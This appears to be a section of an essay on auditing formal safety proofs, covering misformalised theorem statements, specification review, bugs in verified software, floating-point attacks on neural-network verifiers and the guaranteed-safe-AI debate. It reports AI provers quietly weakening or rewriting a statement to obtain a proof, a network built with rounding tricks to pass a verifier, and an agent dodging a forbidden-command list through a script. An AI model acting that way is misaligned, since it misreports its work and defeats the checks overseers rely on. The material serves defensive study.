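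Neither result shows that a particular safety proof must be long. Haken's theorem is about resolution, and safety proofs can use much stronger systems. Gödel's examples are statements constructed to have long proofs, and nobody has shown that a safety property like "this controller obeys the speed limit" resembles them. If a verifier produces a terabyte of cases, we know only that its method needed that many, and a cleverer argument might fit on a page.

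A developer can sometimes make sure that such an argument exists. Let $n(v)$ be the speed that a network of any size wants to add in the next step, and let the controller add

$$s(v) = (20 - v) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big((20 - v) - n(v)\big)$$

instead. This equals $n(v)$ whenever that is within the limit, and $20 - v$ otherwise. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so $s(v) \le 20 - v$, and the braking lemma holds whatever the network does. The proof takes one line, even if the network has a billion units. It works because a simple formula can enforce this property, and no one has found such a formula for most of what people want from a language model.

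## Whether the theorem says what was meant

A checker receives a formal statement and a proof, but not what the statement was meant to say, so it can't detect a misformalisation. Neither can a second checker, or one that has itself been proved correct. Comparator confirms that a submission proves the auditor's statement and not an altered copy, but it doesn't detect errors in the auditor's statement itself. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) therefore recommends that a human check whether the statement says what was meant, while the verifier checks the proof.

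To check whether a theorem says what was meant, a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it but not the proof, so the length of the proof makes little difference. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) mentions theorems about finite groups that are elementary to state, although their proofs rely on a classification more than ten thousand pages long.

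Formal statements take a lot of work mainly when they need new definitions. Browning and colleagues set out to state the main results of recent *Annals* papers in Lean, without proofs. They rated 207 papers from 1, where Mathlib already has every definition, to 5, where writing the definitions would be a major research project. In ten months they stated the results of 36 of the 40 papers at level 1, 11 of the 37 at level 2, 3 of the 56 at level 3, and none of the 74 at levels 4 and 5. The drop partly reflects their decision to start with the easiest papers, but they also say that results in several whole fields are close to impossible to state in Lean at present.

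Suppose each new definition has a 2% chance of containing an error that its reviewers miss. If the errors are independent, a statement with ten new definitions is wrong with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18,$$

and one with a hundred new definitions is wrong with probability 87%. The 2% is made up. Definitions from a well-used library should add much less risk, because people who build on them tend to notice when they are wrong. The Riemann Hypothesis proof had this advantage, since its statement was one line of vetted definitions.

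### Two speed limits that limit nothing

An engineer might describe the speed limit in terms of the remaining margin, 20 − v, which must never be negative. If the author measures speed in whole metres per second and uses Lean's natural numbers, the theorem looks like this:

```
theorem speed_limit (v : ℕ → ℕ) : ∀ n, 20 - v n ≥ 0 :=
  fun n => Nat.zero_le _
```

In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. At a speed of 35, the margin 20 − 35 is therefore 0, which meets the theorem's requirement that the margin be at least 0. The theorem holds for every sequence of speeds, and its proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below zero, with no reference to the controller. Stating the bound as `v n ≤ 20` fixes the problem.

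This convention exists because a function in Lean must return a value for every input. For the same reason, 2/0 is 0 and the real square root of −1 is 0. These conventions are intentional, and experienced users know about them, but they can give a formula that looks right on paper a different meaning in Lean.

A theorem can also guarantee nothing because its conditions are impossible to meet, in which case it is called vacuous. Suppose the controller takes over only when the vehicle is doing at least 30 km/h, and the theorem covers only the times when the controller is in charge. The author copies the 30 from the manual without converting it to metres per second. The theorem now says that for every speed $v$ with $v \ge 30$ and $v \le 20$, the next speed is at most 20. No speed meets both conditions, so there can be no counterexample. The kernel would also accept a proof that the next speed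 is at least 1,000 under the same conditions.

The contradiction is easy to see in a one-line statement, but in a real one the two conditions might be in different files, inside definitions called `Engaged` and `Legal`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a vacuous problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems for AI provers. The problem assumes that no number smaller than N is a period of a certain object, but Lean can trivially prove that some smaller number is (presumably zero, which is a period of everything). Experts can miss such cases. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) re-examines Lean translations that experts had approved, including a faulty one about two permutations that move no element in common. The Lean version required exactly one of the permutations to move each element, which contradicted another hypothesis.

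### How often experts get statements wrong

The best measurement comes from the *Annals* project. Browning and colleagues wrote 50 statements by hand, and people experienced in both mathematics and Lean reviewed each one in depth. The team then ran three AI audits on every file, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations (22%).

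In seven more cases the Lean version was faithful, but the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of $\log \ell$ without requiring $\ell \ge 2$. If $\ell = 1$, the logarithm is zero and the inequality fails. The audits found nothing mathematically significant in the other 32.

The conditions were favourable, because most of the statements were at level 1, so they needed no new definitions, and there was a published text to compare them with. The audits may also have missed some errors, though nobody has found any since the release in August 2026. By 2 October, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50, and a team that found a major theorem suspiciously easy to prove would have had good reason to recheck the statement.

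Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean, had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations by 2 October, when it contained 3,604 statements. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements. The error rate could be higher or lower, because one statement can need several fixes and nobody knows how many errors are left.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for errors with programs that apply fixed rules. For a subtraction of natural numbers, for example, such a program tries to prove that the result can't be cut off at zero, and issues a warning if it fails. It would flag the speed limit above. The programs produced 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five problem collections, with about 10,000 entries in all. For 398 of the warnings, there was also a formal proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. These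 totals count copies of the same problem separately, and half of the 398 are axioms in a single collection. FormalMath, the largest collection, had about one proven defect for every 40 statements. The true number of errors is probably higher, since rules like these can't detect that an author dropped a condition.

None of this directly gives the error rate for statements that already have a proof. A misformalisation can make a statement too strong or too weak. A statement that is too strong is often false, so it has no proof, and if it is true, the intended claim still follows from it. Requiring a proof therefore removes many statements that are too strong but none that are too weak. Weak statements may be overrepresented among those an AI has proved, because they are easier to prove. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Bourigault and colleagues in which only about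 43% of the proved statements were faithful.

An AI prover can expose a weak statement by accident. Harmonic's Aristotle system appeared to solve problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's problems, but the formal version was weaker than what Erdős intended, and no one noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof is a reason to reread the statement. The statement may still be too weak if the proof is long, because a machine can prove a trivial fact in a very roundabout way.

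### Testing a statement by proving other things

An auditor can test a statement by trying to derive facts that should follow from it. In the speed example, the theorem should imply that the vehicle is never doing 35, but `20 - v n ≥ 0` does not imply this. To check whether a theorem is vacuous, the auditor can look for one realistic state that meets all its conditions. Browning and colleagues suggested this sort of test in their instructions to the AI auditors, including special cases of definitions and theorems.

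But such tests cover only the consequences that someone thinks of. In one version from the first section, speeds have the type `Fin 21`, so they can't be above 20 by definition. That version passes the test because it implies that the vehicle is never doing 35, but it still guarantees nothing.

Auditors can also try to prove that the statement is false. Chen and colleagues run Prove2Me, a platform where AI agents build Lean proofs together and can submit disproofs. In one project, an agent proposed a lemma, a second agent disproved it, and the first added a missing condition for a boundary case. This works well on statements that have no proof yet. Once a checker has correctly accepted a proof, nobody can disprove the statement unless the axioms are contradictory, so the auditor of a finished safety proof has to test parts of the statement instead. The auditor can look for a contradiction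 among the hypotheses, or delete a hypothesis and see whether the proof still works. If the speed theorem still holds without `brake`, it doesn't depend on how the controller accelerates.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) makes the search for contradictions a formal part of a benchmark in which AI agents write and verify 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent that believes a task is impossible can submit a proof that no program satisfies a particular specification, or that several specifications conflict even though each could be satisfied separately. For example, a controller might be required to stay below 20 m/s and also to reach 25 m/s on request. Ye and colleagues found several errors this way that human reviewers had missed while the benchmark was being built. They point out that the search shows only whether specifications can be satisfied, not whether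 they are correct or complete. If a company already has a proof that its controller meets a specification, that proof shows the specification can be satisfied, so the search is useful only for the theorem's conditions.

### Searching for a bad system that passes

The most informative way to test a specification for weakness is to look for an obviously unacceptable system that satisfies it. The original `speed_limit` theorem, with real numbers, allows such a system because it limits $v$ only from above. A controller that always accelerates backwards satisfies the braking lemma, since a negative number is always below $20 - v$ when $v \le 20$. The vehicle is soon reversing at 50 m/s, which still satisfies the theorem because −50 is less than 20. To rule this out, the theorem would have to bound the absolute value of $v$, and the lemma would need a second half about negative speeds.

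Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, used this attack on a large scale. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram, and the corrected code has to compute a box around all the plotted points. A specification that only required every point to be inside the box would accept a box that is far too large, so theirs also requires each side of the box to touch a point.

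For each specification, AI auditors tried to write an incorrect program that the verifier would accept. A mechanical version of the attack changed one operator at a time (`<` to `>`, for example) in the correct program and confirmed that most of the changed programs failed verification. The original buggy program also had to fail.

Ma and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications from the description of the issue and the existing code. Three AI auditors judged each specification, and on average only 56% passed. The requirements on the functions a specification covered were too loose in about 4% of cases. In 42.5% of cases, the specification left out part of the behaviour that the issue called for, for instance by covering one function when the repair involved three. An attacker who tests only what the specification mentions will miss these omissions. To find them, the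 attacker has to go through the original request and check which parts the specification leaves out.

That was possible here because each issue came with a known correct repair and tests. Even so, Ma and colleagues describe the auditors' verdicts as evidence, not proof. For a new safety property, there may be no correct system to compare with, and two auditors may disagree about whether the system they found is bad.

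### Comparing the statement with the original wording

The remaining methods compare the formal statement with an informal one. The simplest is to show both to a language model and ask for differences. Ammanamanchi and colleagues did this for 92 problems, most of which had known errors, and asked about six types of error separately. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. These figures imply that it reported an error in about half of the checks where there was none. It was fairly good at spotting wrong definitions and missing conditions but poor at spotting subtle changes in the logic.

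Three false alarms for every real error are tolerable when auditing a single safety theorem, because a person can work through twenty objections in a day or two. With a library of thousands of generated definitions, checking false alarms would take up most of the reviewers' time.

Chen and colleagues use a second translation instead. An AI agent that sees the Lean code, but not the original text, translates the code into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares this translation with the original, without needing to know Lean. In one case, the translation showed that a statement about numbers $n < M$ also covers $n = 0$. For the speed limit with natural numbers, a good translation would show that the margin is zero whenever the speed is above 20, and most readers would notice the problem.

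A poor translation might just be "the vehicle never exceeds 20", because the author obviously wanted that. Language models are good at guessing intentions, which is a drawback for this task. The human reader may also skim. Prove2Me requires whoever proposes a project to confirm every statement in its audited core with a separate click. This guarantees that they opened each statement, but not that they thought about it. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors this method catches.

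Zhao and colleagues try to prevent generous readings by splitting the comparison into small pieces. A language model first breaks the original text into objects, hypotheses and conclusions, without seeing the Lean version. An ordinary program splits the Lean statement in the same way. The model then pairs up the pieces and records how those in each pair are related, with its evidence. The program checks this record and grades each pair from 0 to 3, and the lowest grade determines the overall result. If the text requires $x > 0$ and $x < 1$ but the Lean version contains only $x > 0$, the second condition has no match, and the program records an omission.

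A difference between the formal statement and the original theorem is acceptable if it makes the conclusion stronger or a hypothesis weaker, because the original still follows. If the user wants to accept such a difference, someone has to prove in Lean that the formal statement implies a more literal version of the original.

One of their examples is a sum of five terms that should read $\sum_k (a + kd) = 70$. The Lean version left out the brackets, so the sum covered only $a$ and the formula became $5a + kd = 70$, where $k$ could be anything. A model that judged the statement as a whole accepted it, but the piecewise comparison rejected it.

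The main test used 300 Lean statements that experts had labelled, half of them as faithful. Zhao and colleagues rechecked the labels with a stricter rule, under which a statement counts as faithful only if a reader can see at a glance that it matches the text. Of the 150 statements the experts had approved, 94 passed. Another 36 needed an argument to show that they were equivalent to the text, 12 relied on something the text didn't state, and 8 were not equivalent.

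| Labels | Method | Unfaithful statements found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' original | One overall judgement | 82.0% | 27 | 8 |
| Experts' original | Piece by piece | 87.3% | 19 | 39 |
| Stricter rule | One overall judgement | 63.6% | 75 | 0 |
| Stricter rule | Piece by piece | 77.7% | 46 | 10 |

The piecewise method has the stricter rule built in, which probably inflates its measured advantage, although the overall judge was also told to apply that rule. On the original labels, the piecewise method has a small advantage and raises many more false alarms. In all 46 cases it missed on the stricter labels, the model had classified a real difference as a routine change of notation.

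Suppose 22% of statements are wrong, as in the *Annals* project, and this method flags no problem in one of them. Using the figures in the last row, the chance that this statement is wrong falls from 22% to about 7%. That is useful, but it is far weaker assurance than a kernel provides for the logic. The calculation assumes that the rates for textbook-style mathematics carry over and that a precise original text exists.

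### A disputed specification in cryptography

ML-KEM is a US standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist quantum computers. *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography*, by Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues, points out that standards bodies write such documents in semi-formal English with formulas and pseudocode. Anyone who wants to verify an implementation must therefore first translate the standard into a formal language. The company Cryspen did this in F*, a verification language, for its open-source library libcrux.

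In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, claimed to have found two errors in that translation. The first is in a step that turns a short number $y$ of $d$ bits back into a longer one. The standard calls for $3329\,y/2^d$, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, one adds half the divisor and then discards the remainder:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

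According to the post, Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and would be right for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329. For $d = 1$ and $y = 0$, the result is 832 instead of 0. The post slightly overstates the error when it claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for five values of $d$, including 11, since both give 0 for $d = 11$ and $y = 0$. The second error was a missing conversion in the encryption step, so the specification added two polynomials in different representations.

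In both places the program was correct, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mismatch. No failure appeared because the build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them, yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified. A simple test of an expected consequence, that zero decompresses to zero, would also have exposed the first error.

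Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded to earlier findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that the known bugs were in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform-specific code. He added that not all of libcrux is verified and that Cryspen documents which parts are. His post doesn't address Symbolic Software's claims about the specification, which were published later in answer to it. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reported a total of sixteen vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects, including wrong specifications and unsound axioms as well as bugs in unverified wrappers.

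The two companies are in a bitter public quarrel, and Symbolic Software sells security reviews, so its general verdict on Cryspen deserves some caution. But if the quoted line is accurate, anyone can check the rounding error with a calculator, without trusting either company.

Bhargavan reports a more worrying case from an older library, HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified F* code. Twice in nine years, the developers found an error in a specification and had to change the code as well as the proofs. The verified code had apparently matched the wrong specification, so the proofs were valid but the code was wrong. A proper check would have caught the mismatch in libcrux, but in HACL* there was no mismatch to catch. In its slides *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* (2024), Cryspen tells users that they mostly don't have to read the proofs but do have to audit the specifications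 carefully.

### When the same AI writes the statement and the proof

Someone who misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in both the specification and the program. Ma and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.8. When the model's code failed to resolve an issue, its specification failed the audit 92% of the time, compared with 51% when the code succeeded. Asking the model to write a specification and verify its code against it didn't make the code more likely to pass the hidden tests, and the success rate was about 85% either way. When the model was given a correct specification to verify against instead of writing its own, the rate rose to about 95%.

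An author under pressure to finish a proof also has a motive to change the statement. The LessWrong post *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* argues that people wrongly assume formal work is free of the sloppiness found in other AI output. It observes that most changes to ordinary software also change what the software is supposed to do, whereas nobody can repair a broken proof by changing its goal. A gap in a proof is therefore harder to fix and more often means that the goal is unreachable. The post presents this as lore in the field, with an admittedly invented chart and no data on how often it happens. But the argument explains why a stuck prover might prove something else without saying so. Martyn Thomas (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, quotes Derek Jones's summary of the post, which calls it particularly insidious when a model rewrites a problem into an easier one without showing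 that the two are equivalent.

Freezing the theorem statement before the proof search begins keeps the prover from changing it. Zhao and colleagues' system does this, and Ye and colleagues copy only the sections the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh version of the project before checking it. A frozen statement can still be wrong, so a person or model other than the prover should write it, or at least audit it.

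Some AI safety properties need much more auditing than others. A bound on a network's output needs few new definitions, so a reader mainly has to check that the range of inputs is right. Other properties depend on a word that has no standard definition. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an AI agent never runs a forbidden command, and the author defines this as a command whose text is on a list. The theorem would still be true if the agent put a listed command in a script and ran the script. A better definition would cover any command that deletes protected files, however it does so. But that definition is harder to check, because it requires a formal account of what commands do, perhaps with hundreds of definitions, each of which may contain a mistake.

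People may also disagree about what a word like "isolated" should mean. One reviewer might consider two customers isolated if neither can read the other's data, while another might object that one customer can still see how busy the other is. The tests in this section can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what people want. A developer can prove a theorem for each definition, or state plainly which one the proof uses, and leave the choice to whoever has to accept the risk.

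Nobody seems to have measured how often formal statements of AI safety properties are wrong. The 22% from the *Annals* project is probably too optimistic an estimate, because its authors were experts who mostly used existing definitions and worked from precise texts. The 44% of specifications that failed Ma and colleagues' audit are a closer comparison, because there a model turned an informal request into a specification for a particular system. But those requests concerned ordinary software, where a competent programmer can usually tell whether the result is right.

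An auditor who receives both the statement and the proof from an AI should ask for every earlier version of the statement. If the AI revised the statement thirty times before a proof succeeded, the differences between versions are short and easy to read, and the auditor should closely examine any condition added just before the proof succeeded.

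## Whether the proof describes the system that runs

A formal proof is about a mathematical model. An auditor can find out whether a real vehicle behaves like the model only by measuring and testing the vehicle, or by relying on someone else's measurements and tests.

In the speed controller, the gap arises because the braking lemma limits what the controller may add at the vehicle's true speed $v$, but the controller uses a sensor reading of that speed. If the reading can be off by up to 0.5 m/s, a vehicle moving at exactly 20 m/s can produce a reading anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5 m/s.

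- If the sensor reads 19.5, the lemma lets the controller add 0.5, and the vehicle reaches 20.5.
- If the sensor reads 20.5, the lemma doesn't apply, because it covers only speeds up to 20. The controller could accelerate as hard as it likes.

The author can repair the proof by adding the sensor to the model. Let $r$ be the reading, and assume that it is always within 0.5 of the true speed. The new lemma is

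$$a(r)\,\Delta t \le \max(0,\ 19.5 - r) \quad \text{for all } r \le 20.5.$$

If the reading $r$ is below 19.5, the true speed is at most $r + 0.5$, so the next speed is at most $(r + 0.5) + (19.5 - r) = 20$. Otherwise the controller doesn't accelerate, so the speed can't rise. The theorem holds again, but with an extra hypothesis about the sensor.

That hypothesis needs tests. If $n$ independent readings are all good, then with 95% confidence the rate of bad readings is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 good readings the rate could still be 0.3%, which at ten readings a second means 108 bad readings an hour. Showing that fewer than one reading is bad per 1,000 hours would take about 108 million good readings, or 3,000 hours of driving. These figures assume that faults are independent and that the tests match later conditions, but a sensor that works all summer may ice up in January.

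### Bugs in verified software

The gap is usually narrower for software, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, but it still causes bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

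Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The system Chapar, for example, used algorithms that assume a reliable network, and its proof was valid for a network that never duplicates packets. But its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied the old update again and overwrote a newer value. In one test, a client could see a reply but not the request that had prompted it.

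Two more bugs were in specifications, and the last three were in the verification tools. IronFleet's verification framework could accept incorrect programs if it ran with incompatible libraries or if the operating system sent it a signal. An auditor can partly guard against such bugs by giving the tool a false claim, such as the speed theorem with the limit changed to 5 m/s, and confirming that it reports a failure.

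The components that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, so an auditor can read them closely even if the proof is too long to read. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding the bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones. The three systems were research prototypes, and a commercial product might have a more carefully written shim layer. The proofs still made a difference, since mature unverified systems have many bugs in their protocols.

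In a newer example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. The main theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then attacked the code by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. The author had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified.

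In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other bugs. The first was in code that no theorem covered, the part that reads the headers of ZIP archives. The header of a 156-byte file can give the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tries to allocate that much memory without checking the figure, and crashes. The main theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

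The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap around to zero at $2^{64}$. If $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the sum wraps to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. In Lean's logic, a list of bytes has no such limit, so a proof about the program can't reveal it.

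### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks, including the certificates for ReLU networks described earlier, treat weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The rounding errors are normally tiny, but a network's design can make them large.

Suppose the speed controller's network adds 1,000,000 to its output and then subtracts it again. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so a proof of the original braking lemma still works. In 32-bit floating point, the computer can store numbers near a million only as multiples of 1/16. At 19.02 m/s, the network's exact output is an increase of 0.98 m/s, which is exactly what the lemma allows. But the computer rounds 1,000,000.98 to 1,000,001, the subtraction leaves 1, and the vehicle reaches 20.02 m/s.

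Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a verifier meant to determine whether any small change to an image could change a network's answer. They darkened a photograph until the verifier only just approved it, then searched for a similar image on which rounding errors would change the network's answer. They repeated this for several versions of the same calculation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Each version rounded differently and needed its own search, so a test on one processor is weak evidence about another.

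*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, by Zombori and colleagues, showed how to design a network whose real robustness differs from what a verifier computes. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations for unaltered test images, whereas Jia and Rinard had altered theirs first.

Even a formally verified verifier may prove properties that don't hold for the system that runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified verifier that computes with exact fractions. The verifier measures how far the network's chosen class leads the others, and compares this lead with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the lead can change as the image changes. If the lead is 0.9, the constant is 2 and the image can move by at most 0.3, then the lead can fall by at most 0.6, so the verifier certifies the image.

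On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter, and none at the usual distances. He then altered the network that recognises handwritten digits, using the same trick of adding and subtracting a million. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network put in a different class. Similar changes to two other networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher.

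Rounding is a minor worry if the developer is honest, but a serious one if the developer wants a bad network to pass. A verifier that models only real-number arithmetic can't distinguish the two cases.

### What network verifiers do about rounding

Murray solves this by bounding the rounding error separately. In the example above, suppose rounding can change the lead by up to 0.2 at the original image and 0.2 at the altered one. The lead would then have to exceed 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the new check does not certify the image. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every false certificate Murray found. On most of the networks, it rejects few genuine ones.

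AI tools helped develop the Rocq proof. Murray audited its definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, as earlier sections recommend. But the program that issues the certificates is separate Python code with no correctness proof. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds in the standard way. Murray's extension to systems that replace extremely small numbers with zero is still a pen-and-paper argument.

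Other verifiers vary in how they handle rounding. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, ran in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. The team behind PyRAT, which came third, says its tool accounts for rounding. When a tool reported a violation, the organisers checked it by running the network on the proposed input in onnxruntime, a standard program. They had no comparable test for a claim that a property holds, so a false claim would have gone unnoticed unless another competitor found a counterexample.

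Accounting for rounding can also make a verifier too cautious to be useful. Murray compared his program with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that handles rounding on networks of this size. At 32 bits, ERAN's fast version lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its allowance for rounding was so large.

Another option is to verify the code that runs, with its exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3% and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The largest network had 170,000 parameters, but the tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer.

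One of the test programs computes $x/(|x| + 1)$, which always increases with $x$ in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for 15 and slightly less for 15.000003. A proof that relied on this property would be valid for real numbers but wrong for the program.

A developer can avoid much of this by building the network with whole-number arithmetic, as Jia and Rinard suggest. The controller with 65,536 possible speeds could work this way, and the kernel could then check the same calculation the vehicle performs. For a network that already runs in floating point, the auditor should find out which processor and software libraries the proof assumes, and test the network on those.

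### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Rounding has a precise definition, so a proof can include it. Much of what people fear from advanced AI happens in the physical world or among people, where no such definition exists. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which tries to extend formal proofs to these effects. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
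- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For the speed controller, the world model would include the hills and the sensor errors, and the specification would be the 20 m/s limit. The proposal also allows probabilistic guarantees, such as a guarantee that the risk of harm stays below a cautious bound.

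Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates that all parties can audit with minimal trust. Minimal trust is realistic for the certificate itself, since a checker can do most of the auditing. The specification needs the kind of review described in the last section. The world model is the hardest to audit, because someone has to compare it with the world. It also needs data about the current state of the world, a requirement that appears in a footnote to the proposal.

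Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further and argue that only mathematical proof can give assurance against powerful adversaries. Testing shows how often a system fails on typical inputs, but an attacker looks for unusual inputs that nobody tried. A proof can cover every action available to a defined class of attackers. They also expect AI to make proofs easy to produce. People could then ask an AI they don't trust for a design and a proof that the design is safe, check the proof, and use the design.

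Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but the tool did not verify the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

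Dickson thinks the most worrying AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Gathering the starting data would also be an enormous job. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

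He also asks how an auditor would know that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes. Someone might have changed a circuit, or the factory might have made a mistake. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because a user can't see which model is answering.

### The replies to Dickson

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark mostly want to prove much simpler things. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved body, without having to work out whether the sequence is harmful. If someone tampered with the machine, sensors would erase its secret keys and it would stop working. The proof would cover the signature check and the conditions under which the machine operates, and experts would decide separately which sequences to sign.

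He also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. The total energy of an ideal weight on a spring never changes, so we can put a limit on how far the weight will swing without calculating its path. The speed theorem works the same way, since its induction covers every future step at once. It is less clear that a large neural network surrounded by people has any comparably simple property.

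Omohundro also used bridges as an example. Engineers have built millions of them with approximate models and design rules, and few collapse. A proof assistant could check that an AI's bridge design follows those rules. A critic answered that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that follows every rule and falls anyway. Auditors face the same problem when a proof's author searches for flaws in the checker, but here the flaws are in the engineering rules, which nobody wrote to withstand that kind of search.

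Dickson's objections are convincing against any near-term proof that an AI will do no harm in the world. They are much weaker against the signature check, which avoids the biology altogether. But his question about whether the machine matches the proof still applies to the synthesiser, because its tamper sensor is a physical device, and in the proof it can only be assumed to work.

Current funding leans towards the narrower kind of proof. In May 2026, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency invited proposals for using AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. According to Donaldson, the programme asks teams to build security-critical components that are good enough for real use and to prove their key properties. His own Keystone project, on the software that serves language models, has funding from this call and has only recently begun. The properties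 concern software, so teams can try to prove them without a model of human biology or society.

Keystone will still have to deal with rounding. If its specification defines the next token with real numbers, the serving code can't compute exactly the same function. The proof will have to specify how the code rounds or bound how far its results can differ from the specification's. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference could change which one the model picks.

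### Which assumptions an auditor can test

A good theorem statement lists its assumptions about the system, and an auditor can go through them one at a time. The table does this for the speed controller.

| Assumption | Test before use | Monitor during use | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle uses the network from the proof | Compare the two files exactly | Compare them again at every start | Whether someone could fake the comparison |
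| Rounding errors stay within a bound | Run the network on the same processor and libraries | Recalculate a sample of outputs | Whether an attacker could find a worse input |
| The sensor is never off by more than 0.5 | Compare it with a better instrument | Compare it with a second sensor | Whether both sensors could fail together |
| The road is flat | Survey the route | Compare predicted and measured speeds | Whether the vehicle will stay on that route |
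| Unverified code behaves as described | Read the boundary code and fuzz it | Record errors and crashes | Whether the tests cover what an attacker would try |
| The model leaves out nothing important | Ask outsiders what is missing | Investigate every surprise | Almost all of it |

Monitoring helps with assumptions that may hold on the test track and fail later, but detection takes time. Suppose a slope adds 0.5 m/s², or 0.05 m/s per step. A monitor adds up the accelerations that the controller ordered and compares the total with the change in the sensor's reading. The first and last readings can each be off by 0.5 m/s, so to rule out false alarms the monitor has to ignore any discrepancy up to 1.0 m/s. The slope takes 20 steps, or two seconds, to produce a discrepancy that large. If the sensor errors hide the effect, it takes four seconds, and by then the slope has added 2 m/s that the model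 doesn't include.

The proof therefore needs a safety margin to cover the delay, and the vehicle needs a safe response to an alarm. A vehicle can usually brake, but stopping an AI agent after the alarm may be too late if it has already sent an email or published a file.

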